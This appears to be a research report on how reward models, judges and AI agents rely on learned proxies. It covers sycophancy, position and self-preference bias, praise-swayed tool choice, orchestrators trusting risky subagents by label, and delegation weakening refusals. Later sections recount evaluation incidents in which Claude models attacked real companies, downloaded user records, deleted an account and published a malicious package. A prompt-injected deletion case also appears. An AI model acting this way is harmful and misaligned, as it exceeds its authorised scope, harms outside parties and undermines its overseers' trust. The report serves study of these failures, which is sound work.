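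Fein and colleagues tested how wording affects reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers and leaving the rest unchanged. When the correct answer began this way, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the one without the hedge higher. A model trained on such rewards would learn to sound certain, although a wrong answer does less harm if it admits doubt.

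### Agreement with the user

To measure *sycophancy*, here meaning undue agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model got right on its own. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, even though each model had chosen the right answer without it. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but one of the newer models reached 58%.

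When the suggestion was right, the newer models agreed with it in 84% to nearly 100% of cases. The proxy is hard to remove because agreeing with a user who is right is the correct response. The researchers tried to subtract agreement from the models' internal activity, but they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

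For each question containing a misconception, *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the average reward for 64 sampled answers that agreed with the user with the average for 64 that corrected the mistake. For a significant portion of the questions, the answers that agreed had the higher average reward, so training on those rewards would reinforce agreement with the misconception.

### Position in the list

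The order in which a judge reads two answers can affect its verdict. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, gave six small judges pairs of texts in both orders. Some pairs were school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and the others were student essays with human marks. Five of the judges picked the same text both times in 73% to 84% of cases. The sixth, Gemma-3-4B, did so for only 22% of the school-text pairs, and whenever its verdict changed, it had picked whichever text came first.

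The position a judge favours can also depend on the material. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text in 97% of cases for the school texts but in only 3% for the essays. Subtracting a fixed bonus for coming first would make its verdicts on the essays worse. Other judges lean towards the second position even more consistently. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order affected 908 of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts on a benchmark of summaries. The model chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 of these, and whichever came first both times in only one.

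Repeating a comparison in the same order does not reveal a judge's bias toward the option shown first. *MEDit-Bench* (2026) had language models compare videos edited by humans with videos edited by AI. The human version won 55.6% of the time when it came first and 20.2% when it came second. Three runs in the same order, with Gemini-3-pro as the judge, still agreed with one another in 83% to 87% of cases.

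Reward models usually score one answer at a time, but the position of the correct option within a question can still affect their scores. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions between positions A and D and found deviations of 2% to 28% across positions.

### Answers by the same model

A judge may also favour answers it wrote, as several language models did with résumés. But a judge that prefers its own wrong answer may be unable to tell which answer is right. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's and measured how often the judge voted for its own. They then replaced that answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's, and measured again. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own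 answer as self-preference.

On a reading test, Qwen2.5-7B voted for its own wrong answers 30% of the time, which was 6.5 percentage points less often than it voted for other models' wrong answers, the control. On a test of general helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B voted for its own inferior answers 43.5% of the time, 22.9 points more than the control. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. That share could be higher today, because most of the judges were older models and larger ones tended to show more of the bias.

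The remaining self-preference could come from the style of the text or from information about its author. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges were not told who had made a selection. Among selections of equal quality, judges raised the scores of those labelled as their own and lowered the scores of those labelled as another's, even when the labels were false. Removing author labels is therefore an easy precaution.

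Reward models can favor or penalize the styles of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured how much more probable an answer was under one language model than under nine others, and compared this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some language models' styles.

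### How selection amplifies a small bonus

In an invented example, a model's answers are correct half the time. One in ten is long, whether or not it is correct. The grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.01 for a long one. Readers also value a correct answer at 1, but they subtract 0.3 for a long one because it wastes their time. The system generates n answers and shows the one with the highest score.

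| Answers generated (n) | Chosen answer is correct | Chosen answer is long | Average value to the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 4 | 94% | 21% | 0.88 |
| 16 | almost 100% | 56% | 0.83 |
| 64 | almost 100% | 96% | 0.71 |

With four answers, selection mostly finds correct ones. With 16, there are almost always several correct answers, so the bonus decides between them and can determine nearly every choice even if it looks negligible in the scores. The chance that at least one of n answers is both correct and long is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, and the grader always picks such an answer if there is one. A bonus of 0.5 would produce the same table because it is also smaller than the point for correctness and so leaves the ranking unchanged.

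In RLHF, the size of the bonus does matter. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, with a strength β. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain, the best policy under this penalty is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

With β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 for long answers multiplies the odds of a long answer over an equally correct short one by e², or about 7.4. The share of long answers rises from 10% to 45%, or to 86% if β is halved. The model then writes long answers even when no grader is present.

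### When the measure omits something of value

The reader in this example values brevity, but the grader does not measure it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that optimising a measure that omits something people value can eventually do great harm. Neth's philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization* sets out their model and examines whether its assumptions justify that conclusion.

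The model describes the world by n features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all n, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Because resources are finite, a cost function limits which combinations of feature values are feasible. True utility, the proxy and the cost are continuous and increase with each feature they depend on. Optimisation moves through feasible states towards one that maximises the proxy.

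At that point, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower an omitted feature slightly and use the saved resources on a feature the proxy includes, raising the proxy further. This holds no matter how important the omitted feature is to anyone.

Neth illustrates this with two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can be below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. True utility is x + y, so the best state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. If the proxy measures only happiness, optimisation ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. Starting from 3 of each, true utility would fall from 6 to about 4.25.

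However, someone who started with 2 of each would rise from 4 to 4.25, which is the basis of Neth's first objection. To show that the loss of omitted features is harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed *compactness*, which roughly means that no one can trade features against each other without limit while staying within the cost constraint and above a given level of true utility. Under this assumption, the harm can be arbitrarily large if the lowest possible value of some omitted feature is low enough. But the theorem does not show that it is low enough in any actual case. In the example, beauty cannot fall below zero, which limits the damage.

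Neth also thinks compactness is too strong, because it excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. In his example, optimising happiness alone would miss the best state even if utility had such a limit, so the harm doesn't depend on compactness.

He keeps the argument but replaces the assumption with two others. *Minimal balance* requires that in every best state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Optimising the proxy then misses every best state. *Actual balance* requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that any state with this feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than at the start. Actual balance holds when starting from 3 of each, but not from 2 of each.

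The reader of the long answers is in a similar position to someone who starts with 2 of each. The best answer is correct and short, so the grader misses it as n grows. But even if every answer were correct and long, each would have a value of 0.7, still better than the 0.47 of a single random answer.

The theorems describe where optimisation ends, but Neth acknowledges that they don't show how quickly it gets there. Best-of-64 selection can choose only from the answers the model writes, and the penalty in RLHF keeps the model near its starting point, so neither necessarily reaches the proxy's maximum. Developers can therefore control how strongly they optimise. Neth suggests stopping when true utility begins to fall, which in the table means using about four answers rather than 64. But developers would need something other than the grader's scores to tell when readers are worse off, because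 those scores keep rising.

### Correcting for length

A developer can subtract points for length, or adjust for it when comparing models. Lamparth and colleagues tested a length penalty by training a small Llama model with one of the reward models from the earlier study. As they increased the penalty, the average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words). The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty caused both changes.

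Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and accuracy would have called the correction a success. The researchers call this *reward bias substitution*, where the correction suppresses one proxy and training exploits another that is correlated with it. A likely reason here is that leaving out expressions of doubt makes an answer both shorter and more confident in tone.

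A correction can also work across a whole dataset but fail among the answers that selection compares. One published method adjusts rewards so that length and reward are nearly uncorrelated across all answers to all questions. In Lamparth and colleagues' test on general requests, it reduced the average size of this correlation from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same question, and within questions the four newer reward models penalised length after the correction. In three of them, the within-question correlation was stronger than before.

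The researchers prove that no score based only on a fixed set of test answers can always tell whether a proxy is gone or has moved, even if the true reward for every test answer is known. Training and selection produce new answers, which the grader may treat differently. Developers therefore need to train or select with the corrected grader, then measure at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of the results. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence of this kind to show that it had removed a bias cleanly.

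### Swapping the order

The usual remedy for position bias is to run each comparison in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This prevents an answer from winning by position alone. It also doubles the number of judgments and leaves every other proxy, such as length, in place, because changing the order doesn't change the answers themselves.

Whether the ties matter depends on how the verdicts are used. Brocai and Becker point out that verdicts change mostly when two texts are close in quality. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, reversing a verdict changes the log-probability of the result by the difference in strength between the two texts, so mistakes about close pairs do little damage to a ranking. Gemma-3-4B changed its verdict on 78% of the pairs of school texts, but its ranking still correlated with the human ranking at 0.68. GPT-5.4-nano changed its verdict on only 22% and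 reached 0.69. However, a judge that produces ties is of little use for a leaderboard of nearly equal models, because most of the pairs are close.

### Ensembles and rubrics

Combining several graders helps when their errors differ. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used the majority vote of five judges from different model families to check whether answers followed instructions. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. A vote cannot correct a proxy that most of the judges share. All five of Fein and colleagues' reward models favoured some wrong suggestions from users, so averaging their rewards would probably preserve much of that preference.

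Rubrics replace a general impression with criteria that people can read, which turns part of a learned proxy into a specified one. But the judge still has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion. Pombal and colleagues tested these decisions on programming problems, where running the code shows whether it passes. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if the code was its own as if it came from an unrelated model, although 97% of its verdicts overall were correct. Favouritism may not explain all of this difference, because a model that misreads a problem when writing the code may misread it again when checking.

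In medical conversations, where the criteria are more subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* found that the order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect the result, so position bias can occur even when the grader doesn't compare answers.

A rubric also needs weights, and if developers learn them from preference labels, the weights can reintroduce an unwanted preference. *From Constitutions to Control* describes a reward model with a rubric that included sycophancy. The labels came from a model that followed a written constitution discouraging sycophancy, but training still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because the weight belonged to a named criterion, the researchers could see it and require it to be zero or negative. Developers can't correct a property this way if the rubric leaves it out, although a grader that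 sees only the rubric scores also has less opportunity to learn it.

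## How agents choose tools, suppliers and subagents

An agent has to choose tools, suppliers and subagents before they have produced any work to grade, whereas a grader chooses among finished answers. Users rarely explain how to choose, so the agent needs a criterion of its own, and it often has little to go on except the options' names, descriptions or order. An orchestrator also passes criteria on to subagents that never see the user's request.

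### One delegation, step by step

*AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines a subagent by its instruction, context, tools and model. Its orchestrator sets all four for each part of a task and does none of the work itself. The subagent works only from the instruction and context it receives. It returns a short summary, any files or references it produced, and any error messages.

*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor support a similar arrangement. The arrangement keeps long search results away from the orchestrator, whose decisions tend to get worse as its context fills up. But it also means no single agent sees the reason for the task, the instruction and the work together.

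In an invented example, a user is writing guidance for care homes and asks for reliable sources on whether a common sleeping pill makes old people fall more often. Care homes will change prescriptions based on the guidance, so the user needs studies with dependable results. The orchestrator divides the task into finding sources, comparing them and writing a summary. For the first part, it writes an instruction that doesn't mention the care homes: "Find reliable sources on this drug and falls, for example from government or university sites."

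The orchestrator then picks a subagent, which finds 60 pages. To sort them quickly, the subagent keeps only those whose addresses end in .gov or .edu. It has learned to use the address ending as a proxy for the quality of the research.

Suppose that 30 of the 60 pages are reliable. The filter keeps 24 pages, of which 18 are reliable. The other six include a student's essay on a university server. The filter rejects the other 12 reliable pages, including a large trial in a journal whose address ends in .com and advice from the British medicines regulator, whose address contains gov.uk.

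The subagent reports that it found 24 sources, all from government and university sites, which sounds like what the orchestrator asked for. If the orchestrator opened four at random, it would have a 71% chance of finding at least one of the six bad ones. But opening all 24 would not reveal the 12 missing studies, because the report does not list the pages the subagent rejected.

The orchestrator could also have written the filter into the instruction. The user and the designers would still not have asked for it, but an auditor could find it in the log. The subagent would have less reason to question the filter because it would look like part of the task.

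*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes real runs in which a check did not serve its purpose in this way. In one, the user wanted to add a rule to a file that agents would consult in later sessions. The rule told agents to skip permission checks for system directories. The orchestrator, GPT-5.6-Sol, had one subagent write the rule and another verify it. The second subagent confirmed the rule's exact wording and position but did not consider what it would do, and the rule stayed in the file.

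In another run, GLM-4.7, acting as the orchestrator, asked one subagent to inspect an unfamiliar piece of software and another to install it. The inspection report never arrived. GLM-4.7 then confirmed that the installed files existed and treated the installation as a success, although the software was malicious. The researchers had set both traps, but the orchestrators came up with the narrow checks themselves.

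Orchestrators also seem to have trouble combining results when there is no deliberate trap in the task. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, including research surveys and diagnosing computer failures. A language model scored how well they divided the work, assigned it and combined the results. The scores for combining results were consistently the lowest.

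### Choosing a tool by its description

Agents often find tools in a *registry*, a public directory where each provider describes its own tool. Providers earn more when agents pick their tools, so they have a reason to advertise in these descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested whether agents respond to praise that makes no checkable claim, such as "A world-class weather forecast tool".

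In each trial, one of two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano or GPT-5.4-mini, received a request and two tool listings and had to call one of the tools. Wang changed one thing at a time, for example by adding praise to one listing, and ran every trial with the listings in both orders. Four kinds of praise together raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool by 44 percentage points for nano and 43 for mini. A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a forecast, helped a tool about as much as a single superlative.

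This preference does little harm if both tools can do the job, so Wang also added praise to tools that could not. Neither model ever picked a tool that covered the wrong region or language. But when a tool's numerical limit was too low for the task, praise raised nano's rate of picking it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%. In one case, the task involved a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted files up to 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it.

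The models may therefore rely on praise mainly when the relevant comparison requires some work, such as converting units. Only six of the applications had numeric limits, which is too few to establish this. Wang also calls the results provisional until blind ratings of the praise phrases are complete. Larger models may do better.

The order of the listings also mattered. When the two were identical, both models picked the first more often than the second, by 72 points. In an earlier exploratory experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead favoured the second, picking the first of two neutral listings only 21% of the time. As with position bias in judges, the effect was strongest when the options were hard to tell apart. It disappeared for nano when one tool covered the wrong region.

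A tool's name appears to affect a model's choice less than its description does. *BiasBusters* (2025) scrambled different parts of tool listings and measured how far the distribution of a model's choices shifted, on a scale from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. Scrambling the description of the most popular tool shifted Gemini's choices by an average of 0.42. Scrambling names alone made the choices noisier but had no consistent effect.

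The researchers also tested whether training could cause such preferences. They continued to train a small model, Qwen3-8B, on text full of details about one tool. The tool never came close to dominating the model's choices, so they concluded that familiarity explains only part of these preferences.

### Taking the first offer

When an agent buys something, the options may arrive one after another instead of in a list. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market. Some agents represented customers, and others represented businesses such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent could search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. At first it did not know which businesses could fulfil the order or what they would charge, so it had to ask several and compare their answers.

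The customers' agents were meant to get the best result for the people they represented. But every model in the study was severely biased towards the first proposal it received, so businesses gained 10 to 30 times more of an advantage from responding quickly than from offering better quality. Some models came close to the best possible outcome, but only under ideal search conditions, and results got much worse as the market grew.

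A person who has to telephone ten restaurants may reasonably take the first good offer and stop after two calls, because each call takes time. But an agent can compare ten proposals quickly, and if it always takes the first, its choice depends only on speed. When ten suitable restaurants reply in random order, the agent picks the best one only one time in ten. If one restaurant installs software that always replies first, it gets every order, however bad its food is. Its competitors then have more reason to buy faster software than to hire a better cook.

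The businesses and customers in the study were artificial, and the models date from 2025. The results are good evidence that agents can adopt this criterion without being told to, but the size of the effect may differ in today's markets.

### Choosing a subagent by its label

A badly chosen subagent can do damage because it may get permission to change files. TRUSTFORK, a benchmark published by Mao and colleagues in September 2026, tests whether orchestrators grant this permission based on evidence or on labels.

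Each of its 1,890 tasks gives an orchestrator four subagents and a job that contains a trap, such as a disk-cleaning tool that deletes too much. One subagent has secret instructions to ignore the danger, carry out the attack or seek more control. The other three serve the user. The orchestrator cannot inspect or change the files itself, so it can do harm only through a subagent it has authorised. The researchers obtained 27,826 valid runs from 16 systems, which paired each of eight models with one or more of three *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to its tools and subagents.

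The orchestrators acted on the risky response in an average of 72.0% of the runs where another subagent contradicted it, and the rate for individual systems ranged from 48.0% to 100%. "Acting on" the response means adopting its recommendation or letting it govern what the subagents did, so these rates do not measure harm. With the OpenCode harness, for example, Kimi-K3 had the lowest harm score of any model but acted on the contradicted response in 92.0% of cases.

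In many other runs, the orchestrator had no evidence against any response. Across the eight OpenCode systems, this happened in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, and still in 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

A safer answer often didn't change the outcome. Among tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available in 84.0% but decided the outcome in only 25.0%. In one run, a subagent refused to change a system file because it recognised the change as a security risk. The orchestrator, Kimi-K2.6, then gave the job to another subagent, which called the change safe and made it.

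Consulting more subagents can also strengthen the case for the wrong answer. When orchestrators had to consult all four subagents, evidence against the risky response appeared in 35.2% of tasks, up from 16.2% when they could choose which to consult. But evidence for it also rose, from 39.0% to 64.5%.

To study the influence of labels, the researchers changed the label the orchestrator saw but not the model behind it. Suppose the orchestrator is Minimax-M3 and subagent B runs on GPT-5.6-Luna. A truthful list labels B as coming from another model family, while a reversed list labels it as coming from the orchestrator's own. B has the same abilities and instructions in both cases. If nothing else changes, any extra authority B gets under the reversed list comes from the label, as in Braun and colleagues' test of language skills in Rotterdam.

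Orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were truthful and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The risky response determined the final action in 18.1% of tasks with truthful labels and 25.3% with reversed ones. Another set of labels described each subagent as a "frontier" or an "efficient" model. When these were reversed, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator called the risky subagent first rose from 12.3% to 33.9%.

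An accurate capability label can be a reasonable guide to the quality of a subagent's work. Whether the subagent belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator is a much weaker reason to trust it. Nobody told the orchestrators to use this criterion, so it fits the description of a learned proxy.

The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. In the paired examples that Mao and colleagues print, the models change along with their labels, so some of the difference may come from the models. The results also depend on which subagent is the risky one. If each of the four were equally likely to be risky and the orchestrator still consulted the same number of subagents, a preference for family could not change how often it consulted the risky one on average, because increases in some tasks would cancel decreases in others.

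A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did most of the scoring. In a sample of 96 runs, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time on whether an orchestrator had acted on a contradicted response. But it had access to the displayed labels when it scored the orchestrators' decisions, and Chae and colleagues found that labels can influence judges too. The data on the order of calls are more reliable, because ordinary code extracted them from the logs.

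The researchers also planted a risky subagent in every task. The 72.0% figure therefore measures how orchestrators respond to a risky subagent and a warning about it, not how often they go wrong when all their subagents are honest.

### Instructions from another agent

A subagent also has to decide whether to do what the orchestrator asks. In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 49 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They first made each request directly, then gave it to one copy of the model, which could delegate the work to a second copy. The second copy saw only the first copy's instruction, not the original request or the first copy's reasoning.

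Claude Sonnet 4.6 fully carried out 20% of the requests when asked directly, but only 4% when asked to delegate them, because the first copy usually refused to pass them on. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the rate rose from 31% to 78% with delegation. Depending on the model, delegation can therefore either add a second chance to refuse or remove the first one.

Some of these "full executions" may have been harmless, because the term meant only that the second copy did everything in its instruction, and the first copy had sometimes removed the harmful part. Harmless executions cannot explain DeepSeek's increase. Its first copy made the instruction safe in only 24% of tasks, so the second copy fully carried out a harmful instruction in at least 53% of tasks. They could explain GPT-5's smaller increase, from 22% to 37%, because its first copy made the instruction safe in 69% of tasks.

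Besides adding a second agent, the delegation setup put pressure to perform, such as a deadline, in the first copy's prompt, while the direct requests had none. Without this pressure, DeepSeek's rate was 47%. GPT-4o judged all the responses.

Ying and colleagues propose that a model in a subordinate role complies more readily because the instruction appears to come from an authority. If so, the model has learned to use "another agent asked for this" as a proxy for "this is authorised". That would matter a great deal for agents with access to real systems, since some of these agents have attacked real organisations. But the experiment measured only compliance, so it suggests this explanation without establishing it. The second copy may also have complied because the instruction no longer contained the details that made the request look harmful.

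### Hidden labels, stated purposes and returned evidence

If labels influence an orchestrator too much, developers can hide them. Mao and colleagues tried this with Minimax-M3 as the orchestrator, replacing the subagents' descriptions with neutral letters. They compared eight measures of failure in each of three harnesses, and 20 of the 24 results improved. But harm to the final system, measured on a scale of 0 to 100, fell in only one harness and rose slightly in the other two, from 17.6 to 18.1 and from 20.6 to 22.1.

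Proving that the labels were genuine worked less well, as harm rose in all three harnesses, including from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode. A certificate can confirm which model a subagent runs on, but the danger in these tasks came from the subagent's secret instructions, which no certificate covered.

For tools, Wang recommends that registries put capabilities and limits in separate fields, hide sales text from agents and randomise the order of listings. When the weaker tool's description included praise and a numeric limit that was too small, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials with ordinary descriptions. This rose to 75% when the limits were in separate fields beside the praise, and to 88% when the praise was also removed. Warnings had much less effect. In the exploratory experiments, a warning that some tools were commercial partners changed the choices of only one of five models.

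Random order would stop one provider from benefiting every time, though it would not improve any single choice. Hiding information can make choices worse, because a model's name can be a useful guide to what it does well. An agent that can no longer use one proxy may also turn to another, as happened in training when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length.

Stating the purpose is a more direct remedy for the filter on web addresses. The orchestrator could have added: "Care homes will change prescriptions because of this, so include any well-conducted study, wherever it was published." A subagent with this instruction would have a reason to question a filter that rejected a large trial. Argument supports this remedy, not a measured result. The remedy also conflicts somewhat with the design of these systems. Ruan and colleagues have the orchestrator pass on only the most relevant context,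 to avoid distracting the subagent, and an orchestrator could easily judge the care homes irrelevant to a search for studies.

A stated purpose also helps only if it is true, and a subagent cannot compare it with the user's request unless the orchestrator passes on that request too. General safety reminders are a weak substitute. When Ying and colleagues told DeepSeek's second copy to decline clearly harmful requests, its rate of full execution fell only from 78% to 67%.

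Returning evidence with the result would help with the 12 missing studies. If the subagent listed each page it rejected and why, the orchestrator could see that the subagent had rejected a trial because of its web address. Orchestrators often receive much less. In TRUSTFORK, a safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks with OpenCode and 51.3% with the Pi harness, but only 20.0% with OpenClaw. Risk spread to the final state least often with OpenCode and most often with OpenClaw. The harnesses did not all run the same models, however, so the missing responses may not fully explain this difference.

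Mao and colleagues also tested a rule that required a subagent to gather fresh evidence before each change to the system. The rule improved six of the eight measures with OpenCode and Pi but worsened six with OpenClaw. The researchers link the worse results to how few safer responses reached the orchestrator. The rule also increased the average time per task with OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

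Evidence is most useful before anyone acts on the result. Risk spread to the final state in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator corrected its decision before the first action, and in 56.5% when it did so later. Once a subagent had completed a dangerous action, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

The checking agent must also be able to avoid the original mistake. In one run, a web page contained a hidden instruction to delete a file, and the first subagent obeyed it. The orchestrator asked a second subagent to verify the work. The second subagent opened the same page, confirmed that the first one's summary was accurate, and carried out the same deletion.

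The agent that receives a request can sometimes do the work itself. Ding and colleagues judged that 77 of the 166 office and research tasks in their benchmark needed no subagents, because one agent was efficient enough. An agent that does not delegate such a task can check each choice against the user's own words.

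## When an agent acts against the wrong target

In several security tests in 2026, agents had to work out for themselves which computers a task covered. In a *capture-the-flag* exercise, an agent receives a made-up scenario and tries to break into a computer to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The agent is meant to attack only machines that the organisers built for the exercise. If it has no list of those machines, it needs some other criterion to tell them apart from other people's.

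Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes Claude models that attacked real organisations during these evaluations. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed led to unauthorised access at three organisations.

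The prompts in those runs told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. The models did have access, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the connection open. The prompts also did not list the systems in scope or limit where a model could look for the flag.

### A real company with the right name

In one exercise, the flag was the name of someone who used a fictional company's chat application. Irregular had given the fictional company a name that was also an active web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble with its simulated target, found it could reach the real company over the internet, and assumed that this was the target. It got into a database with several hundred rows of the real company's data.

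Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) describes the most aggressive of the four runs. The model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. The model noted in its written reasoning that the website was real and reachable from its workstation. It downloaded user records, counted 433 users, whom it called real, and tried to work out which of their names was the flag. It also deleted a user's account.

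In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

### Reasons for thinking the internet was simulated

During a different exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found a fictional company's instructions for new developers. The instructions included installing a package from PyPI, the public registry of Python software, but no package of that name existed. The model decided to publish a harmful package under that name and wait for the company's computers to install it.

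Early in the run, the agent wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then gave two reasons for thinking the internet was simulated: it did not recognise the authorities that had certified its connections as secure, and the systems it reached gave the year as 2026. Both the authorities and the date were genuine. A model's training data end before people start using it, which may be why the correct year looked fake.

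The model kept to this conclusion for more than a thousand further actions. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account and thought it needed a phone number to get the address, so it looked for money to pay for a number, a step few exercises would require. When automated scanners began to install the finished package, the model took them for scripted actors.

The package was online for less than an hour and ran on 15 real systems, all of which Anthropic believes belonged to security firms that check new packages. Like Moyes's landmine, the package acted on whatever installed it, so the model did not choose these victims. But one firm's scanner exposed its login details, and the model used them to enter the firm's database. This time the model chose the target, a firm connected with the exercise only because it had installed the package.

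### A search of 9,000 targets

An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target partway through an exercise because the test environment shut the target machine down after 24 hours. The model started looking for the target elsewhere. It tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that the exercise was running in a sealed replica of the entire internet.

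The agent scanned roughly 9,000 targets, including addresses near the lost machine's. It assumed the machines it found there were targets set up for other competitors, which it considered acceptable to attack, and broke into one company's systems. Several hundred actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

Anthropic found another case in August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off access to its own target. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so did not work. It then found and attacked an outside party's machine. The case shows that a model can choose the wrong target without convincing itself that the internet is simulated. None of its reasoning described the environment as simulated, but 87% of the passages treated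 the attacked systems as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility that they belonged to someone unconnected with it.

### Proxies for scope, or a false premise

According to Anthropic, Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was in scope because it had the right name and the model could reach it from the exercise network. Either criterion would work in a sealed exercise, where an agent can reach only what the organisers built. With the connection open, the criteria selected a target the organisers hadn't intended, much as the agent in CoinRun went to the wrong place once the coin was moved. On this reading, the model was using learned proxies for permission.

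A competing reading is that the model reasoned correctly from a false statement. It was told it had no internet access, which implied that any machine it could reach was part of the exercise. On this reading, the fault would resemble the misfiled survey at number 12, and better information would correct it. Anthropic took roughly this view in July, when it called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable.

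The two readings predict different behavior when a model discovers that the statement is false. A model relying on the statement should stop treating reachability as proof of permission. Opus 4.7 identified a live public website, which contradicted the prompt, but continued.

Anthropic also edited the transcript just before such decisions, let the model continue from there, and counted how often it acted against the real company:

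| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
| Domain record of a business several years old | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| Notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| Note in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Signs that the model lacked permission made a large difference, while further proof that the company was real had almost no effect. The model's answers to questions fit this pattern. 89% of the time it said that the company was real, and 75% of the time it said that it had permission itself. When asked what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47% to a real company that had an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to something built for the exercise, and 25% to an unrelated real company, in which case it was attacking an outsider.

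Every time Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation, the agent also conceded that its actions were not permitted. Yet it raised the question of ownership or permission in its reasoning in only 1.5% of reruns. Like the models in *ManagerBench* that could rate harm correctly, it could apply the right criterion when asked but seldom did so when choosing what to do. These edits did not change the company's name or the connection, so they cannot show which of the two proxies mattered more.

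With Mythos 5, the false statement looks like a better explanation, because the model kept describing the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed the results from the run one at a time to fresh copies of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly done so for about 1% during the run. Anthropic calls this *biased reasoning*, meaning the model interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. However, the fresh copies did not see the earlier context, including the false statement in the prompt, so some of the difference could come from the model's trust in the prompt.

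Another experiment is harder to reconcile with that explanation. Anthropic reran the model from the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. If acting outside the exercise had depended on thinking that nothing was real, it should have become much rarer.

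A blunter edit, one added line stating that the host was live on the public internet, did stop the model from publishing the package by its original route in every rerun. In 22% of reruns, though, it searched for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in 40% when the model had read it three turns earlier. The model could follow an explicit limit on scope, but a few turns of its own activity were often enough to override that limit.

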